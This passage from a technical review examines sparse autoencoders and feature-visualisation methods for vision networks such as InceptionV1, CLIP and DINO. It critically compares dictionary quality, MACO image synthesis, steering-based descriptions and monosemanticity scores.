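The last two layers consist of parallel branches that process image regions of different sizes. To save computing time, Gorton used one branch of each, assuming that the network would keep a pattern within the branch whose size suited it best. Earlier research had found the curve-detecting channels of mixed3b concentrated in its 5×5 branch.

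Gorton trained the sparse autoencoders on InceptionV1's activations for images from ImageNet, the labelled photographs on which InceptionV1 was trained. She sampled activation vectors at 10 positions per image and used 5 billion vectors in total, passing over the data about 500 times. Most positions in a photograph show background and produce small activations, so she sampled positions with probability proportional to the size of their activation vectors. The dictionaries are therefore better suited to the parts of an image that produce large activations than to backgrounds.

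For each direction, she divided the range from zero to its highest observed activation into ten equal intervals and drew random photographs from each. Such a panel can show, for example, that a direction responds strongly to curves and weakly to something unrelated, whereas the top photographs alone would show only the curves. The panel still overrepresents strong responses, since most responses fall into the lowest intervals.

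Gorton placed a synthetic visualisation of the direction beside the photographs, and made the same pictures for the channel most similar to it. One direction in conv2d1 seemed to respond to brightness gradients across all ten intervals. Earlier researchers had been unable to categorise the channel that contributed most to this direction. Judging by the SAE, that channel helps detect brightness gradients of several orientations, colour contrasts and complex striped patterns. In mixed3b, the SAE separated a channel that responds to boundaries, especially those with fur on one side, into a general boundary direction and a fur-boundary direction of the same orientation.

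These pairs show that an SAE can find a clear direction where the nearest channel is hard to interpret. They are little evidence of how often that happens, because Gorton chose a clear direction first and then looked up the nearest channel. If she had started with a clear channel, such as one of the known curve detectors, the nearest direction might have looked much the same.

#### Curves in the gaps

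The known curve channels leave gaps in the full circle of orientations. To test whether the SAE's directions cover the full circle, Gorton used artificial images of curves with varying orientation and radius, and measured each response in standard deviations of the unit's activation. Some directions closely matched the known channels, while others responded to orientations in the gaps.

This is the study's strongest result. The test images vary only in ways the experimenter controls, so the conclusion does not depend on how someone interprets a handful of photographs. The result also identifies something that a survey of single channels would miss. However, a mixture of two neighbouring curve channels can respond most strongly to an orientation between theirs, and the response plots alone cannot show whether later layers treat that orientation as a distinct pattern.

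#### The double-curve channel

Channel 359 of mixed3b responds to curves in two very different orientations, and earlier researchers had suspected that it was polysemantic. Of the three SAE directions that relied on it most, two responded to a single curve each, but the third was another double-curve detector.

Gorton suspected that the third direction, which responds to double curves, was a failure of the SAE, and trained two more SAEs with higher L1 penalties. As the penalty rose, the highest activation of the double-curve direction fell and those of the two single-curve directions increased. One would expect this if the activations contain two separate patterns, because an image with only one of the curves then needs only one code, and using a code for both would be wasteful.

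The trend is not conclusive, because the penalty favours narrow directions in general. Bricken and colleagues found hundreds of separate directions for the word "the", such as one for its use in physics texts, and considered whether the L1 penalty was making the SAE too sparse. They thought the language model probably does represent some of these combinations of word and context separately. For the double-curve channel, evidence that later layers use the two curves differently would help rule out an effect of the penalty.

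#### Patterns that cross branches

Gorton describes the paper as a very early report. It presents examples that she chose and believed to be representative, but does not systematically compare directions with channels. She later revised the assumption about branches. When she trained an SAE on all branches of mixed3b together, the most specialised directions had about 80 per cent of their positive weight on the 5×5 branch, while others had almost none there and many seemed to be spread over several branches. In a preliminary experiment on mixed5b, a much later layer, most directions were spread across branches.

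An SAE trained on one branch therefore receives only part of many patterns, and some of its directions may still mix several patterns. This affects the curve results least, because curve detectors were among the directions most concentrated in the 5×5 branch.

### From convolutional networks to transformers

In a vision transformer, unlike a convolutional network, the SAE can be trained on either the whole-image vector, usually called the class token, or the patch vectors. Patch codes directly give a heatmap of where a pattern occurs in the image. The class token's codes do not show location, but the token is usually closer to the network's final output.

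One of the first SAEs for a vision transformer, in 2024, was trained on CLIP's class-token activations for ImageNet images. CLIP is a model that learns to match photographs with captions. The photographs that activated some codes most strongly seemed to share subjects as abstract as taxidermy, Italy or animals eating other animals. For one code, the photographs suggested the label "tennis". A synthetic visualisation supports that label, because it contained rackets, balls and the letters ATP, the initials of the professional players' association. About 26 codes were active per image, and the SAE captured 86 per cent of the variance in the activations. But most of the dictionary consisted of rarely active codes with almost identical encoder vectors, as in Nanda's replication, so the interpretable examples came from a minority of the codes. In a version with fewer codes, one image activated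 6,458 of them, or 39 per cent of the dictionary.

*Prisma* (Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) provides a toolkit with more than 80 trained SAEs that cover every layer of a CLIP model and of DINO, a model trained on images without labels. Each SAE has an expansion factor of 64, which turns 768 channels into 49,152 codes. The table shows results for CLIP SAEs with an L1 penalty, trained separately on class tokens and patches. "Alive" is the share of codes that are not dead.

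| Layer | Class token: active codes | Class token: alive | Patches: active codes | Patches: alive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 935 | 4% | 989 | 100% |
| 4 | 681 | 16% | 965 | 100% |
| 8 | 623 | 82% | 965 | 92% |
| 11 | 386 | almost 100% | 829 | 56% |

In early layers, the class token has collected little information about the image, and a small part of the dictionary is enough to describe it. Joseph and colleagues suggest that information moves from the patches to the class token through the layers, which would also explain why the last layer's patches use fewer codes. But the pattern for patches is uneven, as only 45 per cent of codes were alive in layer 1. The penalty also differed between layers, so some of the variation may reflect the training settings.

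### How sparse is a patch?

SAEs on GPT-2 small typically have between 12 and 74 active codes per input. In ten of CLIP's twelve layers, the patch SAEs with an L1 penalty had more than 768 active codes, so they described a patch with more numbers than the activation vector itself contains. They captured 99 per cent of the variance, but this is weak evidence that they found the right directions because, as Gao and colleagues warn, reconstruction becomes trivial as the number of active codes approaches the number of channels. The argument from the three arrows also fails here, because it relies on patterns seldom occurring together.

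With a stronger penalty, the patch SAE at layer 10 had 89 active codes and captured only 72 per cent of the variance. When Joseph and colleagues instead used TopK to limit the number of active codes to 64 or 128, they still found polysemantic directions and suggested that images might need a higher k. They give several possible reasons for the difference from language. A photograph may contain more information per patch than a text does per word, and CLIP divides an image into only about 50 patches, while GPT-2 can spread a text over 1,024 positions. Training methods designed for language may also suit images poorly.

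Later work suggests that hundreds of active codes are not always necessary. *Mind the Tail* (2026) compared ReLU, TopK and BatchTopK SAEs on patches and chose TopK with 32 active codes as a good balance between sparsity and accuracy. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) also used TopK, training on every layer of three transformers with class and patch tokens together. The number of active codes can also vary by layer. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026), SAEs on DINOv2 had 552 active codes per token at layer 6 and 76 at layer 11, although the SAE at layer 11 was half as wide.

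Explained variance alone is a poor guide to the quality of a dictionary. An SAE in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), with 8,192 ReLU codes for 768 channels, captured 99.8 per cent of the variance in patch activations. The best SAE in *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (2026) captured 81 per cent. It was trained on the patches and registers of a small DINOv2 model, where registers are extra tokens that do not correspond to any part of the image. We cannot infer that the aircraft SAE has the clearer directions without knowing how many codes each SAE used per patch.

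The choice of tokens creates a similar trade-off. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) found that an SAE trained on class tokens at the last layer captured 99.3 per cent of their variance, compared with 94.7 per cent for one trained on patches. But 68 to 86 per cent of the codes in the class-token SAEs were dead, and training on all tokens reduced this share to 37 per cent. Making the class-token dictionary four times as large barely changed the reconstruction.

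### When the reconstruction outperforms the original

Joseph and colleagues found several cases in which replacing a network's activations with an SAE's reconstruction improved the network's performance, even though the reconstruction loses information. In layer 7 of DINO, the replacement reduced the classification loss from 1.885 to 1.869. In CLIP's last layer, a class-token SAE with 64 active codes reduced it from 6.762 to 6.758. The CLIP result is hard to interpret because setting the layer's activations to zero raised the loss by only about 0.15, to 6.909, which is roughly what guessing evenly among 1,000 classes would give.

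Joseph and colleagues suspect that the SAE removes noise but say that the mechanism is unclear. An SAE trained on ImageNet might instead discard whatever does not help to describe ImageNet photographs, which could make those photographs easier to classify. Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, raise a similar explanation for their own results. They trained simple classifiers on class-token codes and on the original activations. For CLIP, the codes raised accuracy on ImageNet from 79.7 to 81.9 per cent but lowered accuracy on artistic renditions of the same classes from 57.5 to 55.8 per cent. For a ResNet, a convolutional network trained only on ImageNet, the codes lowered accuracy on both. These results do not support a general claim that SAEs remove noise from a network's activations.

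Even a dictionary that reconstructs patches well can have directions that are hard to tell apart. In *From Activation to Intervention*, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on the patches of two recent transformers, DINOv3 and SigLIP 2. They found pairs of codes that were active on nearly the same photographs and regions but seemed to represent different properties, such as whether a bird has a pattern and how dense the pattern is. To tell the codes apart, they changed the activations along each code's decoder vector and used a second network to turn the altered activations into an image.

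## Turning a direction into a picture

A concept direction is a list of hundreds of numbers, one per channel, and nobody can read a visual pattern from them. Activation maximisation, which produced the synthetic channel visualisations in the first section, works for any vector in a layer's activation space. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019) uses it to visualise averages of many activation vectors in InceptionV1. But a researcher could measure how strongly an image contains an SAE direction in several ways, and the picture depends on which measure they maximise.

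### Choosing what to maximise

Take a direction with decoder vector w and encoder vector e, and let a be the activation vector at one position of the image. An optimiser could raise

- the readout along the decoder vector, a·w
- the encoder's pre-activation, e·(a − b_pre) + b_enc
- the code, which is what the ReLU or TopK leaves of the pre-activation.

At each step, the optimiser changes the pixels along the gradient of the chosen number. If J is the matrix of derivatives of a with respect to the pixels, the gradient is Jᵀw for the readout and Jᵀe for the pre-activation. The constants don't affect these gradients. For the code, the gradient is Jᵀe while the code is active and zero otherwise.

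The optimiser gets stuck if the code is zero on the starting image. If the pre-activation is −2 on the starting noise, for example, a small change to the pixels might raise it to −1.9, but the ReLU turns both values into 0, so the gradient is zero and the optimiser never moves. With TopK, the code must also be among the k largest to be active. The patch SAEs that Gu and colleagues trained keep an average of 32 codes out of 16,384 at each patch, so the average code is zero at 99.8 per cent of patches. A researcher can start from a photograph that already activates the code, or raise the pre-activation and check at the end whether the code has become active. TopK makes this check necessary because the optimisation may have raised k other codes even further.

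Once the code is active, its gradient equals that of the pre-activation, so the choice is between the decoder and encoder vectors. The difference shows in the two overlapping patterns from the previous section, which have directions (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6). The code for the first pattern has the decoder vector (1, 0) and the encoder vector (1, −1.33). The table leaves out the constants and adds the cosine similarity between the activations and the decoder vector.

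| Image contains | Activations | Decoder readout | Encoder readout | Cosine with decoder vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First pattern | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Second pattern | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Both | (1.8, 0.6) | 1.8 | 1 | 0.95 |
| An unusual texture | (0.6, −0.8) | 0.6 | 1.67 | 0.6 |

Adding the second pattern to the picture also raises the decoder readout, so optimising for that readout produces a mix of the two patterns, although the code stands for only one. In a dictionary with many more directions than channels, a direction can have many such neighbours, and its picture can contain parts of several of their patterns.

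The encoder readout doesn't respond to the second pattern, but it responds more strongly to the unusual texture than to the first pattern. If no training image produced the texture's activations, training never penalised the SAE for responding to them. An optimiser may still find them because it isn't limited to the training images.

Cosine similarity is highest for the first pattern alone, but it ignores the pattern's strength and penalises everything else in the activation vector, although real photographs contain many patterns at once. Some researchers compromise by multiplying the readout by the fourth power of the cosine. In the example, this gives 1.46 for both patterns together and 1 for the first alone, so it still favours the mixture, but by less than the readout alone does. An NMF direction has no encoder vector, and a solver computes its code, so a researcher would normally optimise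 the readout or the cosine.

An optimiser also removes whatever lowers the readout, so the picture shows only what excites the unit. In *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images*, Hamblin, Saha and colleagues (2024) propose studying images that excite and inhibit a unit at the same time, and splitting each one into an exciting and an inhibiting part. They warn that interference between overlapping directions looks the same as real inhibition. In the example with three arrows, adding a cat to a picture of a car lowers the car readout by 0.5, even if the network never uses cats as evidence against cars.

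### One position or the average

The researcher must also choose where in the image to measure the response. *Feature Visualization* distinguishes between maximising a channel at one position and maximising it over the whole grid, and the same choice applies to a direction.

In a convolutional network, the activations at one position depend on a limited region of the image. Optimising for a single position therefore tends to produce one example of the pattern in that region and leave the rest of the image unchanged. Maximising the average over all positions favours filling the image with copies of the pattern. This works better for a texture, which can repeat across the image, than for a face, which may appear as many overlapping fragments. In a vision transformer, each patch receives information from the others, so even optimising for one patch can change the whole image.

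The choice affects real photographs too. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* ranks photographs by the mean code over all positions. Suppose a photograph of a distant bird has a code of 10 at four of 196 positions and 0 elsewhere, while a photograph of a meadow has a code of 0.5 everywhere. The means are 0.2 and 0.5, so the meadow ranks higher. Ranking by the maximum would put the bird first. Averaging dilutes small patterns more when the grid is finer, and one of the encoders in that study has 4,096 positions.

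### Suppressing noise

Without further constraints, activation maximisation tends to produce fine-grained noise that activates the unit strongly but looks like nothing recognisable. Many methods therefore maximise

L(x) − λR(x),

where L is the chosen objective, R is a penalty that is large for unrealistic images, and λ sets the balance between them. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, review the penalties and other remedies that researchers have tried.

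Blurring the image at every step, or penalising differences between neighbouring pixels, removes noise but also real edges. *Feature Visualization* instead represents the image as a sum of waves, from coarse to fine, and amplifies the coarse ones. Fine detail can still build up if gradients consistently reinforce it. The method also shifts, rotates and rescales the image at random during optimisation, so that only patterns robust to these changes remain.

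A stronger remedy is to search only among images that a trained generator can produce. The results look realistic, but it is hard to tell which details come from the network under study and which from the generator.

Waves and random transformations worked on older networks such as VGG but failed on newer ones. To see why, Fel and colleagues used them to make pictures for all 1,000 outputs of a vision transformer, then compared the pictures' average spectrum with that of ImageNet photographs. The pictures had far more of their energy in fine waves than the photographs did. The researchers did not see this with VGG, and suggest that amplifying the coarse waves fails when a network is too deep.

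### MACO: fixed magnitudes, free phases

Fel and colleagues call their alternative MACO, for magnitude constrained optimisation. Each wave in an image has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which determines where its peaks lie. MACO fixes all the magnitudes in advance and optimises only the phases.

A row of four pixels shows how much freedom this leaves. The rows (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, −0.5) both consist of four waves of magnitude 1, if we count constant brightness as a wave. Changing only the phases turns the first row, a single bright dot, into the second, a band with a dark end.

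The procedure has five steps.

1. Compute the magnitude of every wave in a large set of photographs, such as ImageNet, and average over the photographs. This gives r, which never changes.
2. Give every wave a phase φ, and convert the spectrum r·e^(iφ) into an image with the inverse Fourier transform, F⁻¹.
3. Add a little random noise, then cut a random crop, on average a quarter of the image, and enlarge it.
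4. Run the network on the result and compute the gradient of the objective with respect to the phases.
5. Adjust the phases and return to step 2. Fel and colleagues repeat this 256 times.

In symbols, MACO looks for

φ* = argmax E[L(τ(F⁻¹(r·e^(iφ))))],

where τ is the random crop and noise, and E is the average over them. There is no penalty and so no λ to choose, and the optimiser has half as many numbers to adjust.

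The optimiser also can't reduce the overall contrast. In the four-pixel example, the squares of the pixels add up to 1 in both rows, as they would for any choice of phases. An object on a plain background is therefore hard to produce, because contrast that doesn't help the objective must still appear somewhere in the image. Partly to hide this clutter, MACO averages the pixel gradients over all the steps and makes regions where the average is small transparent. This mask shows where the optimiser was most sensitive to changes in this picture, which may not match where the unit responds in photographs.

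Fel and colleagues justify fixing the magnitudes with experiments in which people recognised objects mainly by phase, but one of the studies they cite reached the opposite conclusion for rapid scene recognition. A more serious problem for interpretation is that a unit may respond to an unnatural spectrum. If a direction detects a fine regular grid, for example, the picture would need more energy in one fine wave than photographs have on average, which MACO does not allow. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that a picture might have to depart from natural spectra to reveal what a network responds to.

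### How well MACO works

Fel and colleagues tested MACO on three classifiers' output units, each of which stands for a known class. For 500 classes, they measured how far each picture lay from photographs of the class, using the network's own intermediate activations. They also gave the pictures to six other classifiers and recorded how often these named the right class.

| Network | Distance from photographs: MACO | Distance: older Fourier method | Accuracy of other classifiers: MACO | Accuracy: older Fourier method |
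|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlexiViT | 1,473 | 1,815 | 64–96% | 25–61% |
| ViT | 1,097 | 1,817 | 48–84% | 25–62% |
| ResNetV2 | 1,248 | 1,837 | 82–97% | 20–64% |

MACO did better in every comparison. It also did better on a third score, which compares the whole set of pictures with the whole set of photographs, though its lead for ResNetV2 was narrow (313 against 318; lower is better).

These scores measure realism more than faithfulness. Fel and colleagues left out methods that use trained generators because they would automatically score well on realism. That objection partly applies to MACO too, since it takes its magnitudes from photographs. The test with other classifiers favours pictures of what networks have in common. If one network had learned to recognise sharks by blue water alone, a faithful picture of its "shark" output would show blue water, and the other classifiers might well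 not call it a shark.

On FlexiViT, removing first the random crops and then the noise from MACO made the pictures activate their output units more strongly each time, but also look less like photographs of the class. The average activation rose from about 5 to 8.2 and then to 11.7. MACO therefore doesn't produce the images that activate a unit most strongly.

A test with 174 people gives more direct evidence. Participants chose which of two copies of a photograph, each with a different part hidden, would activate an output unit more. Compared with people who saw no pictures for the unit, those who saw unmasked MACO pictures had about 2.5 times the odds of answering correctly, and those who saw masked ones had twice the odds. The older method's pictures did not help significantly.

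This shows that MACO pictures can help people predict a network's response, at least for output units. But a participant who recognises broccoli in the pictures only needs to look for broccoli in the photographs, whereas a direction in an intermediate layer may have no familiar name. Other researchers have also compared earlier synthetic pictures with exemplar photographs, but this study did not do so for MACO.

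### MACO pictures of concept directions

Fel and colleagues applied MACO to the directions that CRAFT finds in a ResNet50, for all 1,000 ImageNet classes, and published the results on a website called Lens. For each direction, the optimiser aligns the picture's activation vector with the direction, and the site shows the picture next to the crops that match the direction best. The site also lists the most similar directions from other classes, which may help explain why the network confuses two classes.

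Fel and colleagues argue that showing two kinds of picture reduces confirmation bias, which is plausible because the two have different weaknesses. But they did not test how well the pictures of concept directions work, either with scores or with people, so the evidence for these pictures is indirect and comes from results on output units.

Synthetic pictures can also show properties that are hard to notice in photographs. In pictures synthesised for a ViT's outputs, the researchers saw ghostly extra objects, which they interpret as a sign that the network is insensitive to hue. They attribute this insensitivity to the altered images commonly used to train such networks.

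### Generating an image from an altered embedding

Some image generators accept a CLIP embedding, the vector that summarises a whole image, and produce a matching picture. A researcher can therefore visualise a direction in these embeddings by changing its code, decoding the codes into an embedding and giving that to the generator, without optimising pixels.

A 2024 CLIP project made icons for directions using an SAE with 81,920 codes for 1,280 channels, trained on 5 million web images. About 60 codes were active per image. To make an icon, the project scaled the codes of a neutral template image to a fifth of their values, set the chosen code to a constant, and passed the decoded embedding to the image generator Kandinsky 2.2. Constants between 20 and 150 worked well for this generator, and other generators needed somewhat different settings. All these values came from trial and error.

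The pictures are easy to read, but the generator, like any learned prior, turns almost any embedding into a plausible scene. An icon for "fog" may therefore contain trees that come from the template or the generator's training. Changing the code gradually gives better evidence. When the project lowered the code for fog, the fog thinned, and when it lowered the code for an animal, the animal shrank until it disappeared. The generator and the template stay the same throughout, so the code is the likely cause of these changes.

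An image generated this way shows the effect of adding the decoder vector, but not which photographs activate the code, because that depends on the encoder. The method also works only for embeddings that some generator accepts. The SAE in this project captured only 65 per cent of the variance in the embeddings.

### Describing a direction from a blank image

*Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* describes a direction with a sentence instead of a picture. The method uses a vision-language model, in which a language model receives the output of a vision encoder. The researchers give the encoder a plain white image and steer it by adding a multiple of the direction's decoder vector to the activations at every position in one layer. They then ask the language model to describe the highlighted element in the image. This doesn't require searching a collection of photographs,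 although they did use 500 directions to choose how strongly to steer.

The researchers also gave the language model the five photographs with the highest mean code, each with a heatmap, and combined the two methods by steering the encoder while it processed those photographs. To score a description, they used an image generator to make pictures from it and measured how often these activated the code more than random photographs did. A score of 0.5 would be expected by chance.

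| Encoder and layer | Steering a blank image | Top photographs with heatmaps | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, middle | 0.675 | 0.791 | 0.838 |
| Gemma 3, later | 0.773 | 0.857 | 0.908 |
| InternVL3, middle | 0.655 | 0.775 | 0.833 |

Steering alone produced worse descriptions than using photographs did, but combining the two produced the best. In a control experiment on 1,000 directions, steering with the right vector scored 0.691 and steering with random vectors of the same length scored 0.439, so the descriptions depend on the direction and not only on the prompt.

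Individual descriptions can still be wrong. The largest of three language models gave the best descriptions on average, but when shown a blank image without any steering, it described a stylised bird in flight. The two smaller models correctly reported a blank image. A mention of a bird is therefore weak evidence about the vector unless it disappears when the vector is removed.

The descriptions can also include properties that a viewer might overlook in the top photographs because the subjects are more noticeable. Steering with one direction produced a description of a blurred background that creates a sense of depth, and steering with another produced a description of converging lines that recede into the distance.

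### Reconstructing an image from edited patches

To tell similar codes apart, Gu and colleagues edit the activations of a real photograph instead of a blank image, and draw the result. If h is a patch's activation vector, z its code for the direction and w the decoder vector, the edited vector is

h′ = h + (γ − 1)zw.

A γ of 0 removes the direction's contribution, 1 leaves it unchanged and 2 doubles it. The formula adds only the difference to the original activations, so it doesn't introduce the SAE's reconstruction error. Gu and colleagues edit the smallest set of patches that contains at least 80 per cent of the code's total activation, with a minimum of four patches. The edited patches pass through the encoder's last block, and then a separate network trained to rebuild images from patch vectors turns them into a picture.

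One code was active on photographs of birds with pale tail feathers. It could have represented the colour, the pose or prominence of the tail, or flight, and the photographs alone were not enough to tell which. Increasing the code turned the tail white, which suggests that it represented the colour.

Gu and colleagues then tested the pictures by feeding them back into the encoder. The code changed in the intended direction in only 64.4 per cent of cases. In the other cases, even a convincing picture cannot illustrate a higher or lower code.

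The network that generates the pictures has no input for the class token, so Gu and colleagues change a class-token code by editing the patches that influence it. Editing them directly along the gradient raised the codes by an average of 342.5 inside the network, but when the encoder processed the resulting pictures, the codes were 18.5 lower than before. Edits of the same size made from 128 patch directions raised the codes by 91.1 inside the network and by 31.9 when the encoder processed the pictures. These edits changed class-token codes in the intended direction in 87.0 per cent of cases. Anyone who uses edited or generated pictures could also run them through the encoder and check the codes, which would catch many failures that are invisible to the eye.

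### Photographs, crops and heatmaps

Photographs avoid the problem of unrealistic pictures, but the researcher must decide how much of each one to show. The steering study tested two versions of the photographs, one with heatmaps and one with the inactive patches hidden. It used the 300 directions for which steering a blank image and showing top photographs differed most on another score, which measures how well a description matches the active regions. With heatmaps, the language model described an animal for 125 directions that seemed to represent a background, such as the branches around a bird. Hiding the inactive patches reduced this number to 23.

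The problem is less common than these numbers suggest, because the 300 directions are the ones where steering and top photographs differed most. The judgement that a direction represents a background is also based partly on steering, which adds the vector at every position and may itself favour descriptions of backgrounds. Hiding the context can also remove information needed for a good description, since a crop of brown fur may not be enough to recognise an ear. For the middle layer of Gemma 3, descriptions from masked photographs scored 0.723, compared with 0.791 for those with heatmaps.

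Photographs with low codes are useful for comparison. Gu and colleagues measured this with pairs of similar photographs, one with a much higher code than the other. They gave a language model, GPT-5.6-Terra, different kinds of evidence about a direction and had it pick the photograph with the higher code. Random guessing would be right half the time. The table shows GPT-5.6-Terra's accuracy for DINOv3 directions on two bird datasets, one car dataset and ImageNet.

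| Evidence | NABirds | CUB (birds) | Cars | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top photographs with heatmaps | 66.3% | 64.3% | 67.4% | 74.7% |
| The same, with reconstructions | 68.2% | 65.4% | 68.4% | 71.4% |
| The same, with low-code photographs | 73.0% | 70.3% | 73.2% | 76.9% |
| All of these | 74.8% | 71.4% | 74.3% | 76.2% |

Adding low-code photographs helped more than adding reconstructions on all four datasets, and the same was true for SigLIP 2. Adding reconstructions to the other evidence raised accuracy by 1.1 to 1.8 points on birds and cars but lowered it on ImageNet, so they seem most useful for fine distinctions. Written descriptions of the top photographs did worse than the photographs themselves in every case, so replacing the images with a sentence loses some information.

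Photographs with the lowest codes still leave out the middle of the range, which Gorton's panels of photographs from ten intervals cover.

### One direction seen in several ways

Suppose a code responds strongly to white tail feathers and weakly to white car bumpers, and most of the white tails in the dataset belong to birds in flight. Suppose also that its decoder vector represents whiteness. The table shows what each method would probably produce.

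| Method | Likely result | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Top photographs | Flying birds with white tails | Whether flight matters |
| Top crops | White tails without the sky | Whether the colour or the fan shape matters |
| Heatmap | A bright area over the tail | Which property of the tail matters |
| Photographs from the whole range | White tails, with some white bumpers at lower codes | Whether tails and bumpers share one property or are two patterns |
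| Optimised image | White feathery texture, repeated if the objective is an average | Whether weaker patterns, such as bumpers, also activate the code |
| Generated or reconstructed image | A tail that becomes whiter as the code increases | Which photographs activate the code, and which details the second network added |
| Description from a blank image | A phrase such as "white feathers" | Whether the language model would have mentioned a bird anyway |

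Accurate pictures of this direction could still differ, because the encoder selects the photographs while the edited images show the effect of the decoder vector. The encoder responds to tails and bumpers, and the decoder vector adds whiteness. A researcher who labels the direction "white tail" from the photographs would be roughly right about when the code is active but wrong about what it adds to the reconstruction.

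## What monosemantic means and how it is scored automatically

A direction that responds to both white tails and white bumpers may or may not be monosemantic, depending on what counts as a single pattern. Klindt and colleagues point to a long history of failed attempts to find necessary and sufficient conditions for everyday categories. They therefore measure interpretability by people's judgements instead of defining it in advance.

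A practical test of monosemanticity is whether a person given one short description of a unit can predict how strongly it will respond to new images, across its whole range of responses.

### Three hard cases

Suppose a direction's strongest photographs show clocks, oranges and wheels. If "round things" is the right description, the direction should also respond to coins and the full moon. If it responds to neither, only a list of objects will describe it, and the direction is polysemantic. The top photographs could be the same in either case, so a researcher also needs to know which images leave the direction inactive. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (Pach, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) describes channels in CLIP that respond to objects as different as mobile phones and rulers. If "office objects" is the right label for such a channel, it should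 respond to staplers too.

A direction that responds to a dog's face at any angle counts as monosemantic, because "a dog's face" predicts its response. An automatic score may not reflect this, depending on how it measures similarity, because a profile and a front view have few pixels in common.

The third direction responds strongly to parrots and weakly to phones, cups and lawns. The label "parrots" predicts the strong responses but not the weak ones, so the direction is not monosemantic over its whole range. A researcher might ignore weak responses, perhaps because they have little effect on later layers, but would need to state the threshold used, since a high enough threshold leaves a single image and makes any unit look monosemantic.

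### Similarity among the five strongest images

Testing descriptions by hand is too slow for thousands of units, so most automatic scores measure how much a unit's images resemble one another. Klindt and colleagues define an interpretability index for a direction u,

II(u) = (1/M) Σⱼ Σₖ sim(xⱼ, xₖ),

where x₁ to x_M are the M images with the highest readout along u, and both sums run from 1 to M. They use M = 5. A true average over all 25 pairs would divide by M², but the constant factor does not affect comparisons between units.

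Klindt and colleagues mainly measure similarity with LPIPS, which runs two images through a trained classifier and compares the activations at several layers. To check it against people, they used recorded choices from a large experiment on channels in a ResNet50, where participants picked which of two images would activate a channel. They gave a simple program the same pairs, and it picked the image with the higher LPIPS similarity to any of the nine images that activate the channel most strongly. Its agreement with people reached an AUC of 0.71 in early layers (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Agreement was weaker in later layers, so they restricted most of their analysis to an early one. The check supports LPIPS as a rough substitute for human judgement in early layers, but it covers only channels and does not test the five-image index directly.

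They then compared units in a 256-channel layer of a ResNet50 trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. A higher index means more similar images. K-means directions had a mean index of −0.0159, higher than the best SAE's −0.0188. Both kinds of direction scored higher than the channels, though the paper shows the channel scores only as a distribution and doesn't state their mean. K-means also scored higher than NMF and PCA.

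The units of the index are arbitrary, so the gap of 0.0029 between K-means and the SAE is hard to interpret. K-means also has a built-in advantage over the SAE because it groups images with similar activations. In an early layer, such images tend to share colours and textures, and LPIPS measures much the same similarity with another network.

Another result suggests that a channel's own score is a poor guide to what it contributes. When Klindt and colleagues split the channels at the median score and clustered each half separately, both halves yielded directions that scored higher than their channels. They found no difference between the directions from the two halves.

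### The same gap in untrained networks

Klindt and colleagues repeated the analysis on untrained versions of their networks and again found that clustered directions scored higher than channels. Bricken and colleagues had found a similar gap in an untrained language model.

An untrained network has random weights, but its activations still carry information about the image. Each filter responds to an arbitrary mixture of colour and contrast, so the images that activate one channel most may have little in common. However, images with similar colours produce similar activation vectors, so a clustering algorithm can group them, as CRAFT did for a ResNet50 with random weights.

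A gap between directions and channels is therefore not by itself evidence of superposition, which is a hypothesis about how a trained network stores what it has learned. A gap that grew substantially with training would be better evidence, although the learned patterns rotating away from the channel axes could also produce that. The index was also about the same for 128, 256 and 512 K-means directions, so it doesn't indicate that the layer holds more patterns than it has channels.

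The practical claim still holds after the control, since the directions in the trained network have more uniform top images than its channels. But the control raises the possibility that some directions mainly reflect similarities among the photographs and would appear in almost any network that processed them.

Klindt and colleagues found the same effect in human brain scans, where clustered directions were easier to predict than single units. A unit in these scans is a voxel, a small cube of tissue that combines the activity of many neurons, so there was little reason to expect it to respond to only one pattern.

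### Weighting every image by its activation

Units differ in how many images they respond to, so Pach and colleagues use a large set of images instead of a fixed number of top ones. An image encoder, usually DINOv2, turns each image into a vector, and sₙₘ is the cosine similarity between the vectors for images n and m. They rescale each unit's activations so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1. If ãₙ is the rescaled activation for image n, the MonoSemanticity score is

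MS = Σ ãₙãₘsₙₘ / Σ ãₙãₘ,

where both sums run over all pairs of different images.

The formula printed in the paper divides by the total number of pairs instead. That would give a unit that is inactive on most images a score close to 0, however similar the images that activate it were. The reported scores reach 1.00 for sparse codes, which implies that they were divided by the total weight, as above.

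This example uses invented numbers to compare an SAE code with a channel on four images, two of which show parrots. The two parrot images have a similarity of 0.9, and every other pair has a similarity of 0.

| Image | Code | Code, rescaled | Channel | Channel, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrot 1 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Parrot 2 | 8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Phone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Ruler | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

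For the code, only the pair of parrots has any weight, so the score is 0.9. For the channel, the pair of parrots has a weight of 0.9, and the phone's pairs with the two parrots have weights of 0.5 and 0.45, so the score is 0.9 × 0.9 / 1.85, or 0.44. Yet the two units have the same strongest images, and setting the channel's negative value to zero would raise its score to 0.9. With the printed denominator, the code would score 0.12 and the channel 0.14, which reverses their order.

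The effect is far larger with many images. Suppose 100 images of parrots bring a channel to its maximum, and the other 49,900 images lie halfway between its lowest and highest values. Pairs of parrots then account for less than 0.002 per cent of the total weight, so replacing the parrots with random objects would hardly change the score.

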